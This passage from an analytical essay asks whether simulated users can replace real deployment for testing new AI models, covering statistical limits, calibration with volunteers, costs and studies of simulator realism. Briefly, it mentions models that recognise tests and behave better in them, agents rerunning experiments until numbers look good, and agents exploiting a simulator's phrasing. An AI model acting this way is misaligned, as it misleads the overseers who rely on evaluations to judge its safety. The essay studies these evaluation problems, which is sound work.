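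Reed calls the other objection "more fundamental and more speculative". It is that data on people's preferences don't exist until they act. If so, even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator would fail. Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. Reed spends weeks preparing strategies for it, but about five minutes into the game they no longer predict anything. The example shows how hard people are to predict, but not that the information didn't exist. Reed's opponents had habits and plans before the game, and somebody who knew them better might have made better predictions.

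Reed also considers whether automated researchers might invent a learning method so efficient that an AI could learn to handle new situations almost as soon as it is released. Reed doubts it, because the researchers would need varied real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one. Even if they succeeded, the developer would not know before release how the AI would behave afterwards.

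The essay makes an exception for coding, where the text is the task itself and AI companies are their own customers. By the same reasoning, chatting may be one of the easier human activities to simulate, because chatbot conversations are text and the companies have enormous logs of them. But the logs don't record what the cook does after he closes his laptop.

### What Hayek argued, and what he didn't

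Reed calls the point about markets Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, but credits Ludwig von Mises with making it first. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argues that a central planner cannot run an economy well because the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and an estate agent knows about opportunities that will be gone next week. Statistics lose this detail because they lump unlike things together. Prices pass on enough of it for people to act, so when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise without knowing why.

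In this essay, the knowledge already exists, spread among many people, and individuals know how important their own goals are to them. The essay therefore supports the claim that a developer lacks information about its users, but not Reed's stronger claim that the information doesn't exist until users act.

Hayek's 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* comes closer. It describes competition as a way of finding facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused, including which things are goods at all. Hayek adds that people couldn't tell a government agency much of what they know, because they can use that knowledge only once the market shows them what others want. A developer using a questionnaire would have the same difficulty.

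The economist James Buchanan took this argument furthest in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982), claiming that people don't know what they will choose until they enter the process of trading, so even an omniscient planner couldn't reproduce the market's result. But companies routinely predict next month's users from this month's with some success, so his point can't rule out useful prediction. A modest version is easier to believe. The cook may not know whether he prefers encouragement or a lecture about cash flow until he has tried both, but a developer could let him try both without releasing the model to everyone.

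Patel's version relies less on philosophy. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told Patel that image classification is a standard problem. Patel replied that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and that every job involves hundreds of such details, much like those Hayek's shipper knows about steamers. Patel expects AI to improve mainly by doing jobs and pooling what its copies learn, in a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes an earlier statement of the idea, in which this happens even without further algorithmic progress. If Patel is right, a company that uses its models only internally gives up a rich source of experience, though it might still learn something from a simulation.

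### Getting more out of what models already know

Optimists can answer that language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing. The limit on how accurately they can simulate people may therefore be high, and today's simulated users may be far below it.

Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this limit at Google DeepMind in *Persona Generators*. When they asked a model for diverse people, it mostly produced stereotypes. They kept the model fixed and improved the program that prompts it with AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the versions that score best. Each candidate program invented 25 people for a questionnaire, a simulation collected their answers, and six metrics scored how widely the answers were spread. After 500 rounds, the best program scored 0.82 for coverage on questionnaires not used to develop it, compared with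 0.73 for a collection of characters based on American demographic statistics and 0.65 for a generator that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for diversity.

The invented people also matched the spread of real human traits better than characters built to match the statistics, and this took no training of the underlying model on new human data. But the test used questionnaire answers, and a simulator could vary those while still writing every message in the same polite style.

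Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, explain how computation can help despite the inequality. Ordinary mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. To such an observer, an encrypted message reveals as much as the plain text, but nobody else can read it. Xu and colleagues therefore define the information that X provides about Y to an observer who can use only a limited set of prediction methods, V:

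I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y | X) is the smallest average error (measured as log loss) that any method in V achieves when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the smallest that any method in V achieves without X. If t is the decryption procedure, then I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0, so decrypting the message creates usable information.

Processing data can make its information easier to use, which Xu and colleagues describe as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully notes that processing creates no new information, so the inequality still holds. Abundant AI research labour might likewise recover a great deal from the training data about how cooks talk, worry and seek compliments, because people have written about all of that. Nobody has yet written about using next year's model, so the simulator would have to extrapolate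 from how people treated older ones.

### Small studies of real people

The developer can also partly control whether it gets new human data. It could pay a few hundred people to use an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement. Their conversations would be the outside signal E in the inequality.

A small amount of human data can improve a simulation substantially when agents use it well. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) observes that simulated users inherit the cooperative manner of the assistant models that play them. A coding agent searched for programs that would generate more realistic customers, scoring them against real conversations. Agents trained with these customers had 23% more task success with live users than agents trained with the default ones.

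Reed accepts that an AI company could recreate parts of the economy, for instance by building factories and paying the workers to wear cameras, but expects this to be slow and expensive. A user study is much cheaper than a factory, but the volunteers would not be risking their own savings, and a few hundred of them would almost certainly miss the rarest failures. In a fast takeoff, the developer would also need new volunteers for each new model.

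### Finding failures with the wrong mix of people

A simulation can be useful for finding failures even if it gets the mix of people quite wrong. Suppose real users bring up situation x with probability p(x), simulated users bring it up with probability q(x), and the model fails in it with probability f(x). The real failure rate is Σ p(x)f(x), while the simulation estimates Σ q(x)f(x). If one real conversation in 50,000 is about quitting a job on thin savings, and one simulated conversation in 100 is, the simulation will overstate the rate of that failure 500-fold, but it will find the failure within a few hundred conversations. Paglieri and colleagues also argue for covering the whole range of human traits instead of matching their frequencies, since rare users with extreme behaviour often cause the critical failures.

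If q(x) is zero, however, no number of conversations will find the failure. In *Persona Generators*, a language model chose the two or three traits on which people could differ for each questionnaire. Any trait it left out would not count towards coverage.

Developers can catch some errors by comparing simulators. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained against a very predictable simulated user kept earning higher rewards, but its performance with a simulated user running on a different model rose and then fell. The agent had learned to exploit the first simulator's phrasing. *MIMESIS* (2026) likewise tested its agents against nine user models not used in training. But this method can reveal only errors that the simulators don't share, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* found the same two kinds of failure in all four models it tested.

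### Chess and negotiation

Some simulations don't need a model of people. A chess program can play millions of real games against itself, because the rules are complete and each side's only goal is to win. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) explains that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, sound self-play methods converge on a strategy that, if the game is balanced, will not lose on average to any opponent. This guarantee does not hold when players have to cooperate, even with infinite computing power. For example, agents that developed their own language through self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

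*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) trained an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. DORA learned entirely by self-play, on a version of the game without messages, and was superhuman with two players. In the seven-player game, DORA had learned to play well with copies of itself, and a single human-like agent among DORAs lost badly, but a single DORA among agents modelled on human play did no better than average.

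*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) reports that self-play agents ended up as poor models of human players even when their training began with human games. This is a concern for any plan to let agents improve a simulator over many rounds. The 2022 work had more success by keeping strategies close to human play throughout training, and its agent performed well with people. That is encouraging, because it suggests a fixed stock of human games can be very useful. But people were still playing the same game as in the old records, whereas the users of a new model may do something new with it.

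Negotiation outside a board game is harder because the other side's preferences are also unknown. Suppose the cook asks a model to bargain over the rent for his truck's pitch. If the simulated landlords accept $600 a month but real ones refuse anything below $800, the model will learn to offer $600. Real landlords will reject that offer every time, and more practice against the simulated ones won't help.

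Some parts of a synthetic deployment depend less than others on an accurate model of people. Code runs or crashes regardless of who asked for it. Simulating attempts to extract dangerous instructions also depends less on such a model, because the attacker's aim is known and the developer cares about the worst case, although there is no complete list of the methods an attacker might use. Simulating sycophancy and personal advice depends more on modelling people accurately.

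### Cannot work, or cannot vouch for itself

Agents trained on better simulated customers did better with live people. This is evidence against the strong version of the critics' case, at least as a general claim, that simulated users can't stand in for real ones however good the simulator becomes. The strong version requires either that the training data contain almost nothing relevant about people or that people's choices are unpredictable in principle. It is most plausible for preferences about products that nobody has used yet.

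The weak version of the claim is that a simulation may be accurate but cannot establish its own accuracy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 31 simulators with 451 people, takes this position. It recommends simulators for fast, repeatable experiments, but concludes that success with a simulator shows only that an agent can handle that simulator. Claims about real users need separate checks with people.

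A simulator learns how people behave from the data they leave, and those data may not show how people will react to a new model. Suppose two worlds have identical training data, but cooks ignore a new model's flattery in one and quit their jobs because of it in the other. A simulator built from those data would behave the same way in both, so a developer couldn't find out which world it was in by running more simulated conversations. If it would release the model only in the first world, it needs to observe some real cooks, though a few hundred might be enough.

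## What can more simulated conversations settle, and what can they not?

A developer with abundant AI research labour can run about as many simulated conversations as its chips allow. What it learns from the extra ones depends on the kind of error it needs to remove. Sampling error is the luck of the draw, since another batch of conversations would have given a slightly different failure rate. Bias is the difference between the simulated rate and the real one that would remain if the developer ran conversations for ever. Together they determine how far off an estimate will typically be:

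average squared error = bias² + p(1 − p)/n,

where p is the simulated failure rate and n is the number of conversations. More conversations shrink the sampling term and leave the bias where it was.

### A precise wrong answer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model talks real people into a reckless financial decision in 20 of every 100,000 conversations. Simulated users explain themselves more clearly than real ones and trigger the failure only a quarter as often, so the simulated rate is 5 per 100,000. The standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 0.7 per 100,000 after a million simulated conversations and about 0.07 after a hundred million. The extra conversations make the estimate more precise, but it is still about 15 per 100,000 too low.

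A fourfold error is not extreme. One of OpenAI's forecasts was off by a factor of 21.

About 8,900 real conversations, picked at random, would estimate this rate as poorly as the simulation does, because a sample of that size has a standard error of 15 per 100,000. For estimating this rate, even an infinite number of simulated conversations is therefore worth only about 8,900 real ones. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) turns this idea into a method for opinion surveys. The method limits the number of synthetic answers, because with too many the margin of error closes in on the simulated population's average and misses the real one. It picks a sample size small enough to keep the margin of error valid, and treats that size as the number of real people the simulator can stand in for.

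Bias matters less when the developer only wants to compare two models. Suppose the old version fails real users 10 times per 100,000 conversations and the new one 20 times, while the simulation gives 2.5 and 5. Both simulated rates are wrong, but the failure rate still doubles. With a million conversations for each model, the difference of 2.5 has a standard error of about 0.9, which is suggestive. With a hundred million each, the standard error falls to about 0.09 and the increase is clear. A comparison like this, with a grader for sycophancy, might well have led OpenAI to stop the GPT-4o update of April 2025, even if nobody knew how often real users met the problem.

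The comparison works only if simulated users understate both models' failures by the same factor. If the new model recognises tests more often than the old one and behaves better in them, it will look safer than it is, and simulating more conversations will make the developer more confident in that wrong conclusion.

The grader also adds bias, which matters most when failures are rare. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, it will produce about 100 false alarms for every 5 real failures in the example. Abundant labour helps here, because agents can carefully reread the 105 flagged conversations. Failures the grader missed are harder to find, because somebody would have to reread the other 99,895.

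### Ruling out rare failures

Often the developer sees no failures and wants to know how reassured to be. If a failure has probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np is ln 20, or about 3. So after n conversations without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. To rule out a failure rate of one in ten million at that confidence, it needs about 30 million conversations without a failure.

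This bound applies to simulated users. If real people trigger the failure four times as often, the same 30 million conversations rule out only rates above one in 2.5 million among real users.

A small test can even mislead less than a large one. In the reckless-advice example, a developer that ran only 10,000 simulated conversations would most likely see no failures and correctly conclude that the rate was below 30 per 100,000. A developer that ran a hundred million would wrongly conclude that it was between 4.9 and 5.1.

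Extrapolation can replace some of the volume. A model's answers vary, so each query has some probability of producing a given bad response. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the highest such probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set. From a modest test, they could forecast behaviour such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis across up to a thousand times as many queries. At that ratio, 30,000 queries could partly substitute for 30 million. But the method forecasts what happens with more queries of the kind the developer already has, so if simulated users wrote them, it forecasts behaviour with more simulated users rather than real ones.

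### Testing the dangerous cases more often

A developer doesn't have to simulate situations in the proportions in which they occur. It can over-sample the risky ones and correct the arithmetic afterwards. In the notation of the previous section, where p(x) and q(x) are the shares of real and simulated conversations about situation x, and f(x) is the model's failure probability there,

real failure rate = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x).

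Each simulated conversation gets the weight p(x)/q(x), its probability in real use divided by its probability in simulation. Quitting a job with little savings came up in one in 50,000 real conversations and one in 100 simulated ones, so each simulated conversation about it counts as 1/500 of a conversation.

Suppose the model gives bad advice in a tenth of conversations about quitting a job, or once in 500,000 conversations overall. Measuring that rate to within about 10% takes around 100 failures. The developer would need 50 million conversations in natural proportions to collect them, but only 100,000 if one in 100 is about quitting a job.

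The weight p(x) depends on how often real users raise a subject. If the true share is one in 10,000, the estimate will be five times too low, and simulating more conversations will not reveal the error. Logs from older models can supply a reasonable p(x) only for subjects that users of the new model will raise about as often.

Reweighting also becomes unreliable when the simulator raises a subject too rarely. If a situation is 100 times rarer in simulation than in real conversations, each simulated instance counts 100 times, and one chance failure can swing the estimate. Reweighting corrects only how often situations occur, so it can't help if real cooks mention their savings in passing, or not at all, while simulated cooks describe them in the first message.

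Over-sampling therefore suggests that the developer should use simulation to estimate f(x) and another source to estimate p(x). Simulation is fairly good at estimating f(x), which depends mostly on the model.

### A billion conversations that count as a hundred

The standard error formula assumes that every conversation is an independent piece of evidence. Conversations written by one simulator are not, because they share its quirks. Let r be the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them, or equivalently the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from those common quirks. Then n conversations carry as much information as

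n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

With r = 0.01, a billion conversations count as at most 100. The first thousand already count as 91, so the other 999,999,000 add only nine. A simulator with r = 0.01 is not especially bad. For a behaviour that appears in about half of conversations, its rate is typically off by five percentage points, which is also the standard error of a poll of 100 people.

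This is the bias argument in another form, with the shared quirks as the bias of one simulator drawn from all those the developer might have built. In the reckless-advice example, a typical error of 15 per 100,000 corresponds to an r of about 0.0001, which gives the same limit of roughly 8,900 conversations.

There seems to be no good measurement of r for simulated users talking to a chatbot, but research on related uses of language models suggests that r can be high. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify software and estimated a correlation of about 0.52. By the formula, the five were equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. The paper credits the underlying idea to Kish (1965). This figure overstates the problem somewhat, because models also agree when they are all correct.

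*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids this by comparing items that have the same correct label. On one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings. Even for the model whose ratings were least correlated, going from ten ratings to twenty raised that number only from 1.81 to 1.89, and more ratings could not raise it above 1.99. So a developer gains little by asking one grader the same question twenty times.

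*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes a consistent finding in earlier work that simulated survey samples vary too little and flatten or caricature groups. Too little variation also makes the developer's margin of error too small, because the developer calculates it from the spread of the simulated answers. Correlation between the answers makes this worse.

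Using several simulators should help. Ten independent ones, each with r = 0.01, would raise the ceiling from 100 to 1,000. But *When Synthetic Users Fail* found that different models can make the same mistakes, so an eleventh simulator from the same family would add much less than an independent one.

### Correcting the simulation with real people

A small sample of real conversations can show the developer how large the bias is, something none of the methods so far can do. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to combine a few trusted measurements with many easily produced predictions, without assuming anything about how accurate the predictions are.

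Applied to simulated users, the method goes roughly like this. The developer recruits 2,000 volunteers to use the unreleased model and records whether it fails each of them. For every volunteer it also builds a simulated user with the same profile and the same request, runs that conversation, and records whether the model fails there. Then it runs a much larger number, N, of simulated conversations with people of the same kind. The estimate is

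real rate ≈ simulated rate in the N conversations − (simulated rate in the pairs − real rate in the pairs).

Say that the simulated rate is 4%, and that in the pairs the model fails 6% of real people and 4% of simulated ones. The correction is −2 points, and 4 − (−2) gives 6%. The standard error is

√(σ_d²/n + σ_s²/N),

where n is the number of pairs, σ_d² is the variance of the difference between the simulated and real outcomes in a pair, and σ_s² is the variance of the simulated outcomes. With a million simulated conversations, the term containing N almost disappears. The uncertainty that remains comes from the 2,000 pairs, and its size depends on whether the simulated cook goes wrong in the same cases as the real cook.

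| Method | Fails only in reality | Fails only in simulation | Standard error (points) | Worth in real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 real cases alone | – | – | 0.53 | 2,000 |
| Adding a weakly matched simulator | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0.50 | about 2,300 |
| Adding a well-matched simulator | 2% | 0% | 0.31 | about 5,800 |

Both simulators give the same overall rate, 4%, so the developer has to look at the pairs to tell them apart. Another 999 million simulated conversations would reduce the better simulator's standard error by less than a thousandth of a point.

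A simulator can also make the estimate less precise. If its failures were unrelated to the real ones, the standard error would rise to 0.69, and the developer would do better without the simulation. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing a weight, λ, between 0 (ignore the predictions) and 1 (use them in full). In the example, the best λ for the weakly matched simulator is about 0.59, which lowers its standard error from 0.50 to 0.46.

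With the best weight and plenty of simulated conversations, n real cases give as much precision as n/(1 − ρ²) real cases would alone, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes in the pairs. The two simulators in the table have correlations of about 0.49 and 0.81. A simulator would need a correlation of about 0.95 to make each real case count as ten. If there are no real cases, the formula gives zero however many conversations are simulated.

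Researchers have begun to use these methods on simulated people. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that simply pooling synthetic and real data often gives badly biased results. Its method generates each synthetic example from an individual real text to create the correlation it needs. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference by transforming the simulated answers before correcting them, and improves on earlier methods in tests with simulated personas on four real datasets. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) studies this kind of correction alongside prompting and fine-tuning. These studies cover surveys and text labels, and a long conversation in which the user reacts to the model is harder to match.

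### What a small sample can't correct

The guarantee's conditions are harder to meet during a takeoff. In the basic version, the real cases must come from the same population as the cases the developer wants to know about. Cases from volunteers or from users of last year's model don't quite meet that condition. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some kinds of shift between populations, but the developer has to know something about the shift.

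The simulator must also be independent of the real conversations used to correct it. If agents spend a weekend tuning the simulator on the same 2,000 conversations, it will match them closely and the correction will be too small. The developer has to hold back some real conversations that the agents never see, and should probably enforce this strictly if the agents have been caught rerunning experiments until the numbers looked good.

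*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers can't infer the quality of a synthetic sample from the general ability of the model that produced it, and have to establish it for the particular procedure and use. A new simulator would therefore need a check with fresh volunteers, just as a new model would.

Someone also has to judge whether the model failed the real people it talked to. At five minutes each, 2,000 conversations would take a careful human reader about 170 hours. An AI grader would be quicker, but its mistakes would then be treated as correct judgements.

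Rare failures are the biggest limitation. If 20 in 100,000 conversations fail, a study of 2,000 volunteers would probably find no failures, and the developer could say only that the rate was below 150 per 100,000. Measuring the rate to within about 10% takes some 500,000 real conversations, or about 174,000 if they are combined with a simulator as well matched as the better one in the table. Either number would require a limited release rather than a user study. Calibration with a few thousand people can probably correct estimates of common behaviour, such as flattery in 6% of conversations. For rare failures, the developer would have to multiply a simulated f(x) by a p(x) from older users and hope that both still hold.

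### Could the simulation outnumber the public?

The optimists' claim about volume depends partly on money. In a public conversation, the developer mainly pays to run the model, and some users' payments offset that cost. In a simulated conversation, the developer pays to run the simulated user, the model under test, the tool simulator and the grader. If all four cost about the same, a given computing budget covers a quarter as many simulated conversations as public ones. Cheaper models can fill the other three roles, perhaps less realistically, but they can't replace the model under test.

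ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to TechRound. OpenAI confirmed that number in July 2025 and has not published a newer one, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*. The number is probably higher now. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) says that more than a billion people use ChatGPT, about twice as many as in spring 2025, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. Five billion messages a day seems a fair guess. At five messages to a conversation, that makes a billion public conversations a day, or 90 billion over the 90 days that Patel proposes.

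If a short simulated conversation costs 10 cents for all four roles, which is a guess, matching 90 days of ChatGPT would cost $9 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* for Epoch AI. The investment-data site Sacra notes that this total covers more than serving customers, so it is an upper limit on what Anthropic spent answering the public. At 1 cent a conversation, matching ChatGPT would cost $900 million, which a leading company could afford if it cared enough.

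However, computing is scarce, and the simulation would compete with everything else for it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus attributes the third-quarter loss primarily to $5 billion of short-term computing and a $2 billion charge for matching donations. Short-term computing costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts, so a developer that suddenly wanted billions of extra conversations would pay a premium. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a made-up example of a company that puts 66% of its computing into improving its models' capabilities. In a race, testing would have to take computing from that share.

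The capacity for running AI agents is growing, which makes more simulated conversations possible. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Jason Li, Epoch) measures that capacity, but *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla) estimates that demand is growing much faster than supply. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) gives an upper estimate of nearly two billion agents that could soon exist worldwide. If every one played a person, they would outnumber ChatGPT's users by almost two to one. But that estimate assumes cheap models, and one company would have only some of the agents.

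A simulation larger than ChatGPT's public use is possible but would be a strange use of money. Ruling out a one-in-ten-million failure rate among simulated users would take 30 million conversations. At 10 cents each, they would cost $3 million, or about 40 minutes of Anthropic's spending on computing. If they were hour-long agent tasks instead, at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues' agents cost, the tested agent alone would cost $120 million, or roughly a day of that spending.

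Paying 2,000 volunteers $50 each would cost $100,000, excluding the cost of reading the transcripts. A million simulated conversations would cost the same. In the calibration example, the simulated conversations alone leave the developer's estimate two points from the truth, however often it repeats them, while the volunteers alone bring it to within about half a point. A company short of time might still skip the volunteers, because recruiting them takes weeks and the simulation takes an afternoon.

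## How closely do simulated users match real ones, and does more effort close the gap?

The last section's examples used invented errors. To measure real ones, researchers give the same tasks to people and to models playing people, then compare the conversations. So far, role-play simulators differ from people in ways that make the model under test look better than it is. Fine-tuned simulators match people more closely, but they need records of real users. This need complicates the idea that AI research labour could improve a simulator while the newest models stay inside the company.

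### People and models on the same 165 tasks

The fullest comparison is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026). It uses τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents with 165 tasks. In each task, a customer has an errand, such as returning an air purifier or changing a flight, and the agent has to complete it by reading and editing a database within the company's rules. A program then checks whether the database is in the right state. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues replaced it with 451 people, recruited online in the United States, who covered every task three times, and then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout.

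They summarised the match in an index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four of these compare behaviour: style, how users give out information, how they handle clarification, and how they react when things go wrong. The other two compare the agent's success rates and the users' ratings of it. For a behaviour that appears in a share M of simulated messages and a share H of human ones, the score is

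100 × 2·min(M, H) / (M + H).

49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a politeness score of about 48.

One group of participants scored 92.7 when compared with another, so that is the practical ceiling for simulators. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Style was the weakest area, where people scored 87.4 and no simulator scored above 60.8.

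About 29% of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In the air purifier task, the agent asked for a name and postcode, and the person typed only those. When asked which order it was, the person replied "I am not sure". The return took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, took three. It wrote in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't have the order number, stated the refund method and thanked the agent. In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to go ahead with something else.

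These habits make the agent's job easier. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users, and its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. An agent that never has to ask for missing information or deal with an irritated customer has fewer chances to fail. Likewise, if a line cook typed only a single line, the model would have to think of asking about money itself.

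Simulated users also give higher ratings than real ones, which matters for the preference signal. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the questionnaire that participants answered after each conversation. It rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance by 18%. The database check was no substitute for people's opinions either. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that failed the check, and had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those that passed.

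The participants were also role-playing, since they didn't own the air purifier, and a customer with real money at stake might be even less patient. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by starting from 1,000 real chatbot conversations on 16 subjects and giving seven simulators the same goals. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2, told to act as a human user, wrote 659. Simulated users also gave much more positive feedback and disclosed more about themselves. The match varied by subject, so a simulator that closely matches real users on travel planning might still match them poorly on mental health.

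### Who gets simulated badly

An average gap can hide a much larger one for some users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent. They sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by how often the agent had succeeded with simulated users. They then measured calibration error, the average difference in percentage points between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users.

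The error was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group, 39.4% of the time against 50.6%. The gap was widest among people over 55, at 33.4% against 52.1%, though only 22 African American Vernacular English speakers of that age took part. Seshadri and colleagues had chosen tasks whose simulated success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. On average, the simulation was therefore almost exactly right for the white speakers and more than ten points too optimistic for the Black speakers.

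They also found that simulated users made the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones look too easy. Part of that is probably an artefact of ranking the tasks by five simulated runs each, because a task that failed all five partly through bad luck will look easier when anybody else tries it. The difference between the groups is more trustworthy, because everybody drew from the same pool of tasks.

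Simulated and real conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the real ones. In most of the real failures, the user had misunderstood something, left something out or only partly followed the instructions. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution, when real customers needed an agent that handled confusion better.

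The choice of simulator also changes the result. The same agent had a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed simulators between two versions of an agent could easily mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent.

### Does a more capable model play a better user?

If simulators improved as models did, a takeoff would partly solve the problem by itself. There is some evidence for this. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested 45 models on 20 sets of survey answers and behavioural experiments. The model had to predict what share of a group of people had chosen each answer. Its score was

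S = 100 × (1 − d(P, Q) / d(P, U)),

where P is the real split of answers, Q is the model's prediction, U is an even split, and d is half the sum of the absolute differences between two splits. (In practice they averaged the denominator over each dataset.) Suppose 70% of people would divert a runaway train and 30% would do nothing. An even split misses by 20 points. A model that predicts 58% and 42% misses by 12, so it has closed 40% of the distance and scores 40.

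The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Within each family of models, the score rose by about the same amount with each doubling of model size. With more reasoning effort at run time, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose only from 27.8 to 29.0, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 40.8 to 39.5. Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning produces answers too rational to match people, who mostly go by quick judgement. This matters for the optimists because thinking time is one of the easiest things for a company with abundant AI labour to increase.

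Zhou and colleagues found much less benefit from using more capable models. They compared their index with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. A higher rating reliably went with a better simulation only among OpenAI's GPT models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer and stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

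The two studies test different abilities. In SimBench a model reports on people, and larger models have more information about them. Across eight models, SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. In τ-bench the model has to act like a customer, which includes forgetting the order number and losing patience. It may have learned that customers write three-word messages and still not write them, because companies train their assistants to be clear, patient and thorough. SimBench also included very small models, ten of which scored worse than guessing an even split, so there was more room for size to help.

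Some SimBench results support this explanation. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Tuning helped most on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as people's answers became more varied, and on the most divisive questions tuning made the models worse. Models also simulated stated opinions better than choices such as which gamble to take, and did worse on particular groups than on the general population, especially groups defined by religious practice.

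Both studies used models that are now old. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, October 2026) is more recent. It tested simulators on 2,000 goals taken from real chats, using three detectors to try to tell the simulated users' messages from real ones. A conversation passed if at least one detector classified the simulated user as real. GPT-5.6 Sol, instructed to play the user, passed 10.2% of the time. The other five assistant models passed between 2% and 5% of the time, so capability may help a little. Stronger models might do better, but the improvement would have to be very large to close the gap.

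### Better instructions

The simplest way to try to improve a simulator is to write it a better prompt. Zhou and colleagues targeted the known faults of their simulated users by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and get frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for real users. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for real users, and emotional messages became rarer instead of more common. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Liu and colleagues got a similar result when they gave GPT-5.2 a persona suited to each conversation, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. Its average output rose from 659 words to 2,102.

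These were single attempts by people, and AI agents could make thousands. In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) tested something close to this for users of conversational search. An automated loop compared simulated messages with real ones, proposed changes to the simulator's prompt, and kept only changes that did not hurt performance on held-out real data. They then trained a classifier to tell real from simulated messages and measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen simulated message as more artificial than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

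The classifier scored 0.88 against the default simulator and about 0.85 against the best prompt the loop or the researchers found. Showing the model real, terse messages made its own messages about as long as people's, but the AUC was still 0.94. The loop improved measures such as message length and politeness, raising a combined style score from 0.56 to 0.76. Without the check against real data, the score reached only 0.63, which wasn't significantly better than doing nothing.

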